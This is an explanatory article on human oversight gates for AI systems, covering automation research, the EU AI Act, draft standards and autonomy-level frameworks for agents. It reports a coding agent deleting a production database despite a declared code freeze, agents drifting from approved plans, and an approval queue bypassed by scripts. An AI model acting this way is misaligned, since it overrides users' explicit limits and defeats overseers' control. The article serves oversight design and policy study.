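# Human oversight gates for AI systems: independence, reviewer workload, training and the authority to stop

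## What is a human oversight gate, and why is a person's presence not enough?

A human oversight gate is a point at which an AI system's action waits for a person's decision, or at which a person can stop the system. A radiologist who confirms an AI system's reading of a brain scan before it enters the patient's report works at such a gate. So does a programmer who approves a command before a coding agent runs it. Similar gates existed earlier in aircraft cockpits, industrial control rooms and weapons authorisation, and they are now a standard response to the risks of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In the United States, "keep a human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

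That phrase only describes a position in a workflow. Decades of research on automation give reasons to doubt that the person in that position catches errors.

### The parts of a gate

A company might use an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction, to pay its suppliers. The agent is the generating system, the AI system whose actions are under review. It reads an invoice and prepares a transfer to a bank account that the supplier has never used. Software outside the agent holds the transfer and sends a request to a reviewer, the person who decides on individual items. The request includes some evidence, which may be the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's payment history, or only the agent's own one-line summary. The reviewer approves, refuses, corrects the amount or passes the case to a colleague. The gate then releases or cancels the transfer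 and records what the reviewer saw and chose. A separate control, the stop, halts the agent altogether, including any payments that have not yet come up for review.

Each of these parts can exist only on paper. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes the stated control (a policy sentence such as "a person reviews all outputs"), the mechanism that makes it operate, and the evidence that it operated in a given case. A reviewer may have the formal right to reject an item but have several hundred items to clear before the end of the day. A log may record that someone clicked "approve" but not what that person had in front of them.

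When the person can act matters just as much. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Approval can prevent a bad transfer, whereas supervision can detect one and may limit the damage if the bank can recall the money. However, approval limits the whole process to the speed of the person. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, singles out real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

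Agents make this distinction less clear because, as the Mondaq commentary points out, someone who approves a goal at the start of a long task has not approved the data the agent consults, the messages it sends or the records it changes along the way. The term "human in the loop" is also used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where human feedback becomes training data. A user who clicks through an agent's permission requests may be filling all three roles at once.

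Besides the reviewer, a gate needs two other roles. The supervisor watches the running system, audits samples of its work and can halt it. The accountable owner is the named person who sets the gate's rules and answers for the results. One person may fill several roles, though often with drawbacks. The user of an AI agent, for example, wants the task finished but must also object to bad steps. Mitchell and colleagues connect this arrangement with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many routine requests. Adding people does not solve the problem by itself, and someone still has to own the rule for who decides what. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) worked through a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would dissolve between them.

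### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and the person knows this, is able to carry out the action, and wants to. From these requirements they derive four conditions, and they call oversight effective if and only if all four hold.

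Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a worker sees a factory robot swing towards a colleague, understands the danger and hits the stop button at once, but the wire behind the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option, and they extend the term to workplaces that ignore an overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. For example, a button that halts an entire production line gives its operator causal power even if pressing it is expensive. The amount of power an overseer needs varies. For a tool that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking and report the fault to the provider may be enough.

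Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. In the payments example, the reviewer can refuse the payment, has time to review it and wants to prevent fraud. But her screen shows only an amount and a confidence score. She approves the payment because she cannot open the invoice that shows the changed bank account.

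The self-control condition requires that people can choose a course of action and follow it through. Consider a supervisor who watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles. His displays are good, his halt command works and he takes the job seriously, but the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. Someone whose mind drifts will soon miss information, so in practice losing self-control tends to reduce epistemic access too, an overlap that Sterz and colleagues acknowledge.

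A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to the other interests at stake. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system lacks such intentions and, with full information and full authority, overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of duty can do similar damage. A personnel manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates has a reason to ignore an unfair ranking if correcting it means inviting people who appear weaker.

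On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So if an organisation gives its reviewer a stop button that does not work, or a screen without the information they need, the reviewer is not morally responsible for an error that gets through, whatever the job description says.

The scheme is conceptual and does not specify how much of each condition a given setting requires. It helps diagnose why a gate fails but gives no figure for how often. Some measures can also either strengthen or weaken oversight. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but if only those who override the system must file a report, some will let a doubtful output through to avoid the paperwork.

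Gaube and colleagues offer a more measurable definition, which came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition includes the word "deliberate" because oversight does not arise by accident, and an organisation has to appoint people to it and train them.

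The Dagstuhl group describes three levels of ambition. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects faulty outputs and leaves sound ones unchanged, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. Most gates aim at error detection, but synergy is a useful corrective because it also requires the reviewer to let sound outputs through. A reviewer who refuses every payment has a perfect catch rate, meaning the share of faulty items stopped, but also blocks every valid payment to suppliers.

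Even the best reviewer at a single gate will also miss some problems. Unfairness towards a group, or a model's slow loss of accuracy, may show only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore supplement the real-time layer with a systemic layer, where developers or safety officers examine aggregate results, and a compliance layer.

### The irony of automation

A reviewer who starts out well equipped may not stay that way. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

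Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After a long spell of watching the automatic controller, the expert may perform like the novice. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and less other work than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. It also takes time to understand the current state of a plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must step in at once can't do this. The first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never acquire those skills.

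Monitoring is no easier. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious problem is that if a company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than people, a person cannot check in real time that each decision is right, and can at most judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

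Bainbridge's article argues from industrial experience and earlier studies, and some of it carries over to AI better than the rest. A reviewer of loan decisions has no fine motor control to lose, but the points about knowledge, attention and competence apply fully. Mitchell and colleagues extend the irony to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of their evidence comes from people who write essays with a language model, which is quite different from reviewing decisions. They also cite more relevant research on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan said and that code which passed its tests was correct. Such shortcuts save time, but they fail in the cases the gate exists to catch. It is not yet clear from the evidence how much of this is lasting loss of skill and how much is ordinary haste.

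### Green's survey and the burden of proof

Most government rules ignore these difficulties. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policy documents with research on what people can do when they work with algorithms. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the European data protection regulation does. Others stress the need for human discretion when an algorithm informs a decision, as Canada's directive on automated decision-making does.

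He finds two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies require of them. They defer to wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias, and they also override advice that was right. Training and displays of the system's confidence have helped in some studies and not in others. The second is that, as a result, a rule that relies on human oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe and lets vendors and agencies escape accountability while front-line staff take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the position of these staff the "moral crumple zone", a term the European Union briefing also uses. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so shields the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

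Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the individual to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify using one for the decision at all, and must give empirical evidence for the form of human oversight it proposes. Those justifications then go to democratic public review, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after approval. Public review has no obvious counterpart in a private company that runs an AI agent on its own accounts. The demand for evidence applies easily, since a company can test whether its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them.

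Green's survey predates the spread of AI agents, but agents have hardly made the reviewer's job easier, because they produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can examine them. In February 2025, Green repeated to the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and tight schedules, in remarks reproduced by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

Sterz and colleagues think it is too quick to conclude that gates are useless, and they cite studies in which people did identify the errors of automated systems. They also describe a division of labour that, for certain tasks, made human and machine together more accurate than the usual arrangement. A classifier produces a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability that the correct one is among them. If the set contains one answer, the machine decides, and if it contains several, a person must choose from them. These results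 show that human failure at a gate depends partly on how the gate works. They do not refute Green, because they come from particular tasks with a particular division of labour, and the policies he surveyed specify neither.

A gate can therefore reduce harm when all four conditions hold, and anyone who relies on it should provide evidence that they do. The conditions will not hold for some systems. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

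Where a gate is feasible, its effectiveness depends largely on five properties. Placement determines whether a refusal comes early enough to prevent anything. Independence keeps the reviewer's evidence and incentives from depending entirely on the system under review. A bounded load leaves time and attention for each case, and training preserves the knowledge that Bainbridge saw fading. Stop authority is a named person's written power to halt the system without first asking permission. It gives the supervisor causal power, provided that the stop mechanism works.

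## What do law and technical standards require?

European law requires some of these properties, mainly through Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system and put it on the market. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices fits none of those areas, so these two articles don't require a company to hold the agent's payments for approval.

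### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

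A recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants, for example, must be able to understand the software's capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. If it tends to rank people with career breaks too low, she needs to know that before she relies on the list.

The person overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. This is a modest requirement, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This shows that clinical expertise is not enough to protect against the bias. The figure does not give the clinicians' error rate or show whether a warning would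 have helped.

Article 14 also requires that a recruiter overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 82 might mean an 82 per cent chance of good performance, or only that the applicant ranks above 82 per cent of the others. A recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge how much applicants on either side of the cut-off differ.

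The recruiter must also be able, in any particular situation, to choose not to use the software, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is the hardest to provide once an output has taken effect. She can quickly move an applicant back up the list, but she can reverse little if the software has already sent a rejection and the applicant has taken another job.

Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. The article sets no time limit for halting.

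This list covers most of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give the overseer epistemic access, and being able to override or stop it gives causal power. Awareness of automation bias contributes a little to self-control. The list omits the fourth condition, fitting intentions, so a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have all five abilities and still approve the ranking without scrutiny.

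### Overseers, workload and the two-person check

Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Authority takes more than a working override button. For example, a recruiter hardly has authority over an AI system's ranking if her manager reprimands her each time she departs from it.

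Neither article sets a number for workload, such as a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per shift, or a catch rate that reviewers must reach. A deployer could give one recruiter 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each without a break. A regulator might reply that nobody can oversee effectively at that speed, or that "necessary support" includes time, but would have to argue the point case by case. The deployer could respond that the third paragraph of *Article 26*, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

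A numerical limit on reviewer workload could still come from the provider's instructions, which deployers of high-risk systems must follow. If a provider tested its software with reviewers who took five minutes per case, it could write that figure into the instructions as a condition of use. However, providers have little commercial reason to volunteer a limit that makes their products more expensive to run.

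The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, for example a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This guards against false matches but doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because there is then no match to confirm. The word "separately" is the closest Article 14 comes to a rule on independence, and it leaves open whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

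Union or national law may set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exception is wide, and it covers settings where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. National Law Review reports that it moved the date for those systems, which include the recruiter's software, to 2 December 2027. The rules, including Article 14, will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

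The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

### Human involvement and high-risk classification

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee make the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that classification depends on a system's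 intended purpose and area of use, and adding a person changes neither. Once its system is high-risk, the company must provide human oversight.

Bauer describes the draft more narrowly, as refusing an exemption only where the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. On that reading, a company whose reviewer can overturn it might still qualify for the exemption. The sentence that Data Protection Report quotes contains no such condition.

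Other laws, such as the European data protection regulation, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. This gives an organisation a reason to add a person, even one who approves everything, because the decision then arguably falls outside the rule. The draft guidelines remove that incentive from the AI Act. Green's wider complaint still applies, because Article 14 relies on people to catch errors that he doubts they can catch.

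The guidelines are not yet final. Consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and in September the European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft. *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the expected adoption date. Until then they are not binding, although national authorities will probably consider them when interpreting the Act.

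### The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 leaves the engineering detail to standards. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting the relevant one, prEN 18229-3. According to the *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, the standard covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. It is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

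The full draft is for sale, but its table of contents is public in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN. The headings show which topics the draft covers, but not what it requires. Several fill gaps in Article 14. The draft has clauses on the time available for a reaction, "overload and conflict", testing for automation bias, and reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have a separate clause, as does the transition to a safe state. For biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of the human reviewers and technical means of blocking any identification that nobody has reviewed.

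The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Judging by these headings, approval before each action is not a separate category, and only the biometric clauses clearly describe a gate that holds an output until someone has looked at it. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and Gaube and colleagues also accept that such cases exist.

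The treatment of workload looks brief. The clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias each share a page with four other headings. That leaves enough space for a duty to consider overload, but probably not for a method of calculating how many cases a reviewer can handle.

DIN published the German edition of the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. At this stage, called the enquiry, CEN's national members cast a weighted vote and must justify any vote against, so the text may still change. Later in October, the European Parliament's research service reported that one of the standards requested by the Commission, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

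Once the EU's Official Journal lists a finished standard, a high-risk system that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider of recruitment software could then cite its compliance with the oversight standard and would not have to argue from the general wording of Article 14. A table in an annex to the draft standard matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act that they are meant to cover.

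The presumption of conformity would help providers more than the people affected by a particular decision. Software can meet every clause on override functions and still be used by an employer who gives reviewers 72 seconds per applicant. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) also lists international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, as in development, but only a harmonised European standard can create the presumption.

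### What a regulator can observe

Even a complete standard might lead regulators to check the wrong thing. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to override the system. When the system is right, this ability can't be seen in the output, because a careful reviewer and one who approves everything produce the same result. The ability also decays when the system works well, much as Bainbridge warned. Regulators can observe procedure, such as an appointment or a training record, but Bauer considers that a poor proxy for the ability to override. Some deployers offer even less evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

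Bauer's remedy is for a provider to pledge to pay a sum if the job fails. A provider whose staff can rescue a failing job expects to pay rarely, so it can afford a pledge that would cost a weaker competitor too much. Clients can then use the size of the pledge to judge whether a provider has such staff, which they can't tell from the output.

If a job is worth v and the client can prove a failure with probability θ, the pledge must be at least v/θ to compensate the client fully on average. For a job worth €100,000 with a 50% chance of proof, that is €200,000. The provider also needs enough capital to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a sum twice the actual loss. Failure is harder to prove when the AI system and the tool that checks it are built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model), because they tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers θ and so increases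 the necessary pledge.

Courts' willingness to enforce large pledges depends partly on whether people expect it. Under English law, a court may enforce a payment above the actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Here, that interest would be keeping people able to step in when the AI fails. But clients pay for that ability only if pledges can certify it, and pledges can certify it only if courts enforce large ones. Bauer therefore models the highest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce as a fixed point, a value that holds once everyone expects it. A multiple of 1, which only compensates for the loss, is always a fixed point. At that level, no pledge is large enough to be informative unless proof is certain, so courts see no interest to protect and continue to award only the loss.

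A more generous fixed point exists under some conditions. In the calibration for England, the market moves towards it if participants expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, and falls back to compensation if they expect less. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push expectations below that threshold, and restoring the insurance would not raise them again.

The model assumes that nobody can observe the capability directly, so the mathematics does not establish the objection. Bauer checked the core logic with a proof assistant, but that check is not evidence for the assumption. The parameters are calibrated, not estimated from data, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. He also discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm.

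The Act's drafters could answer that inspectors can test much of Article 14. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system halts, or override an output and check whether the change takes effect. The drafters could add that Article 14 treats oversight as protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so oversight need not address every risk alone. A single workload figure would also make little sense for both face recognition and credit scoring.

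An employer can test whether a reviewer is paying attention, which her ordinary output may not show, by placing known errors (seeded faults) among the real applications in her queue and counting how many she catches. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias suggests that its drafters think such measurement is possible. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) expressly requires a deployer to run such a test, and an employer that never runs one can still show an inspector a training certificate.

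## Which actions should wait for a person?

Outside biometric identification, European law does not list the outputs that must wait for a person's approval, so organisations must decide this themselves. Holding every action for approval isn't practical, because an agent can take hundreds of steps in one task, which can cause approval fatigue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for software security, where AI systems now write code, defend networks and search for flaws. The rule rates each class of action on five criteria to set the maximum autonomy the system may have. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so there is no evidence yet that organisations that follow the rule prevent more harm.

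### Five criteria and five levels

Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because people can recover from an error if they can undo it.

A decision's time-criticality depends on how the time available for it compares with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a reviewer needs ten minutes and an attacker will finish copying a file in two, approval to stop the copying comes too late.

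Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check the property that matters. Ghanem ranks conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs highest. A second AI model counts only if measurements show that it doesn't tend to miss the first model's errors.

Adversarial exposure is high if an attacker can influence the information behind an action, or if the action changes something the AI system itself relies on, such as its training data or alarm thresholds.

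The rule assigns each class of action one of these levels as a maximum:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act themselves |
| L2, approved | Prepares the action and carries it out after approval | Approve or refuse each action |
| L3, bounded | Acts alone within fixed limits | Set the limits, watch, halt if necessary, and audit a sample |
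| L4, full | Acts alone | Find out afterwards, or not at all |

An action may reach L4 only if its consequences are minor, it can be reversed quickly and automatically, it has a strong independent check, and its exposure to adversaries is low. An action that meets all but one of these conditions may reach L3. An action that is too urgent for human review may also reach L3 if it is either reversible or verifiable.

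Actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse belong at L2, provided there is time for an informed review. An action can go no higher than L1 if it is hard to verify and either has serious consequences or is highly exposed to adversaries. People always make some decisions, including whether to change the system's requirements, replace a model or disable a control.

The accountable owner decides what counts as "high" or "low". This lets each organisation fit the rule to its own risks, but two organisations can then rate the same action differently.

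### Four actions by one agent

Suppose a company's security team uses an agent that sorts alerts, blocks suspicious network addresses, edits the code for customer logins and deletes databases. Ghanem's examples cover the first three actions, but readers have to work out the level for deletion from the rule.

Sorting alerts can reach L4 because it changes nothing on the network and staff can check whether the ranking drifts. This rating is somewhat generous, since attackers cause some of the activity behind the alerts and can try to make a break-in look routine. An owner who rates the exposure as high would limit sorting to L3, which adds a mandatory audit.

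Blocking an address reaches L3 if each block expires automatically. An attack can do damage before a person finishes reviewing it, and a mistaken block ends on its own.

Editing login code reaches only L2. A mistake could let strangers into customers' accounts, and the change can wait for a proper review. Developers can revert the code in minutes, but that doesn't recover data an intruder has already copied. Ghanem also wants the reviewer to form a view before reading the agent's explanation.

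Deleting a production database, the live one that customers depend on, has serious consequences and is hard to reverse, so it can reach L2 at most. If nothing independent can confirm that the deletion is right, it also meets the condition for L1. The rule has no explicit tie-break, but L1 is stricter and therefore safer. At L1, the agent may recommend the deletion, but a person carries it out. L2 would be easier to defend if separate software confirmed that no application had used the database for 90 days and that a backup could be restored.

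Instructions are a weak substitute for these limits. During a publicised trial of a coding platform in 2025, an agent deleted a live production database even though the user had declared a code freeze. The data could be recovered from a snapshot. The vendor responded by separating development data from production data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Ghanem concludes that the important boundary was reversibility rather than the instruction.

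A backup makes an action reversible only if the agent can't destroy the backup too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the primary data and the recovery data.

### Envelopes for fast and routine actions

At L3, the accountable owner sets an envelope of actions that the agent may take, within limits, without asking each time. For example, the owner might let the agent block up to 50 addresses an hour, for one hour each, but exclude those of the company's payment provider. For an agent that tests attacks, Ghanem suggests using an isolated copy of the system with no outbound network connection.

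Envelopes are meant for actions that can't wait for a reviewer. Suppose a server is sending customer records to an attacker and a competent reviewer needs five minutes to confirm it. The records would be gone by the time she finished, and a ten-second approval would be too quick to be a real review. With an envelope, the owner can decide in advance when the agent may disconnect a server, and require a tested way to reconnect it.

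Ghanem says the machine may not take an urgent action that doesn't fit inside an envelope. As a result, some attacks will succeed that a fast agent could have stopped. His rule allows an urgent action that is verifiable but irreversible, such as wiping an infected server after an automated check, but his definition of an envelope requires every action inside it to be reversible. An owner should keep to the stricter definition, because the automated check will sometimes be wrong.

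A supervisor can veto the agent's actions or halt it while it works, and reviewers later audit a sample. Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, this arrangement catches more errors than asking a person to approve every action. Nobody has tested the prediction directly, although research on complacency among people who monitor reliable machines supports it indirectly.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 blocks a day and 20 are wrong. A random 5 per cent sample contains one wrong block on average, so a reviewer who checked all 1,000 would do worse only by missing nearly all 20 errors. Sampling does better if the errors share a cause. The sample has a nearly two in three chance of including at least one wrong block, and an auditor who recognises it may find the faulty rule and lift all 20 wrong blocks. Sampling is much weaker against isolated errors, and it can't repair harm that is already permanent.

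Ghanem would handle growing volume by widening envelopes rather than making each approval more superficial. Raising the limit from 50 blocks an hour to 500, for example, could remove hundreds of actions from individual review without any reviewer seeing a request that looked unusual. Each widening is recorded as a decision, with the name of the person who accepted the risk and the evidence they relied on, so that someone can reverse it if the evidence proves wrong.

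*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, because an owner can learn little about how an agent will handle database changes from its good record on documentation. The record should include proposals that people rejected or modified, or that timed out, as well as those the agent carried out.

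Jarmak cites one practitioner's protocol that gives an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95 per cent of its proposals unchanged. No measurement supports that threshold, and any agent would pass it if its reviewer approved everything, so the system's owner also needs to check whether reviewers catch errors planted on purpose. Even with a perfect reviewer, an agent that takes 100 faultless actions in a row could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent.

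### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is based on similar criteria. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, not a law. This is the current version. The first dates from 22 January, according to the digital development ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

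The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. Users may add their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The framework also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually. This addresses a gap in Ghanem's rule, which rates whole classes of action and so can miss an unusual action within a routine class. For example, choosing a delivery route is routine, but a route twice as long as the median should go to a person for approval.

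*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement an escalation trigger and lists low confidence as one possible signal. That signal is useful only if the agent is uncertain when it is wrong, because a confident mistake would pass without review.

IMDA's framework also recommends denying an action by default if the approval system fails or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. Jarmak's own approval queue did the opposite when it failed, because missing components let scripts bypass it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) instead sends unfamiliar actions to a person, after software has blocked everything on a list of forbidden actions and then allowed everything on a list of safe ones. This keeps unfamiliar work moving, but the person may not know enough to judge it.

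Dayos, an automation company featured in IMDA's framework, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and production deployments. The case study shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rates, so readers cannot judge from it whether the tiers are in the right place.

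Dayos puts password resets in a tier where it treats every action as reversible, which is questionable. Staff can reset a password again, but if the agent gives an impostor access to an employee's account, the impostor may already have read the employee's emails, and a second reset can't undo that. Owners should therefore judge reversibility by an action's effects, not by whether a setting can be changed back. IMDA's framework makes a related point about contracts and sales, which are hard to reverse because they create obligations to other people.

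Another option is to delay the effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme with a middle tier in which the agent notifies the user and gives them a short time to cancel, for example 30 seconds. If the user is in a meeting and misses the notification, though, an outgoing email is sent without any human check.

### Gates on actions, plans, releases and permissions

A gate on a single action lets the reviewer judge something concrete, such as the exact amount and bank account of a payment, without having to predict what the agent will do next. But these gates generate many requests, and each request shows only a small part of the task.

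A gate on a plan gives the reviewer more context. Suppose an agent plans to move customer records to a new system by copying them, checking the copy and deleting the originals. A reviewer who sees the whole plan can add a week's delay before the deletion. IMDA's framework suggests that, for complex work, having people edit a plan may be more productive than having them only approve or reject it.

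A plan only describes what the agent intends to do. IMDA's framework warns that agents can drift from an earlier plan, although Mitchell and colleagues report that developers assume they will follow it. Software should therefore compare each step with the approved plan and return any departure to the reviewer. Jarmak similarly argues that a modified action needs new approval if the modification changes what the person authorised.

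A release gate lets the agent work freely where nothing takes effect, such as in a draft folder or a separate copy of the code, and a person reviews the finished result before it is released. Jarmak notes that code review gives people unusually good access to evidence, since they can inspect the exact changes, run tests and delay the release. The approval should apply only to the version they inspected, because otherwise the agent could change the work after approval. Reviewers can still miss one bad line among thousands in a large release, and the gate can't cover a phone call, which takes effect as it happens.

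Permission changes are rarer, but each one affects many later actions and can look like an ordinary approval. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another case in IMDA's framework, permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a shell command, a text instruction to the computer's operating system, is permanent for that project or command. A developer who approves one command may therefore be approving future uses of it. Tencent reduces this risk with monitoring that can require fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious. On Ghanem's account, a standing approval widens the envelope, so the accountable owner should grant it, not a developer in the middle of a task.

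The payments agent described at the start could combine these gates. A person might approve the plan for the monthly payment run and separately approve any transfer to a new bank account. The accountable owner would decide whether the agent may use another of the company's accounts.

### When harmless steps add up

Rating actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) explains that someone can split a harmful goal into plausible steps, so that the intent becomes apparent only across the whole interaction. Ordinary errors can also accumulate. In an example from IMDA's framework, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to far too much or too little stock being ordered in later steps.

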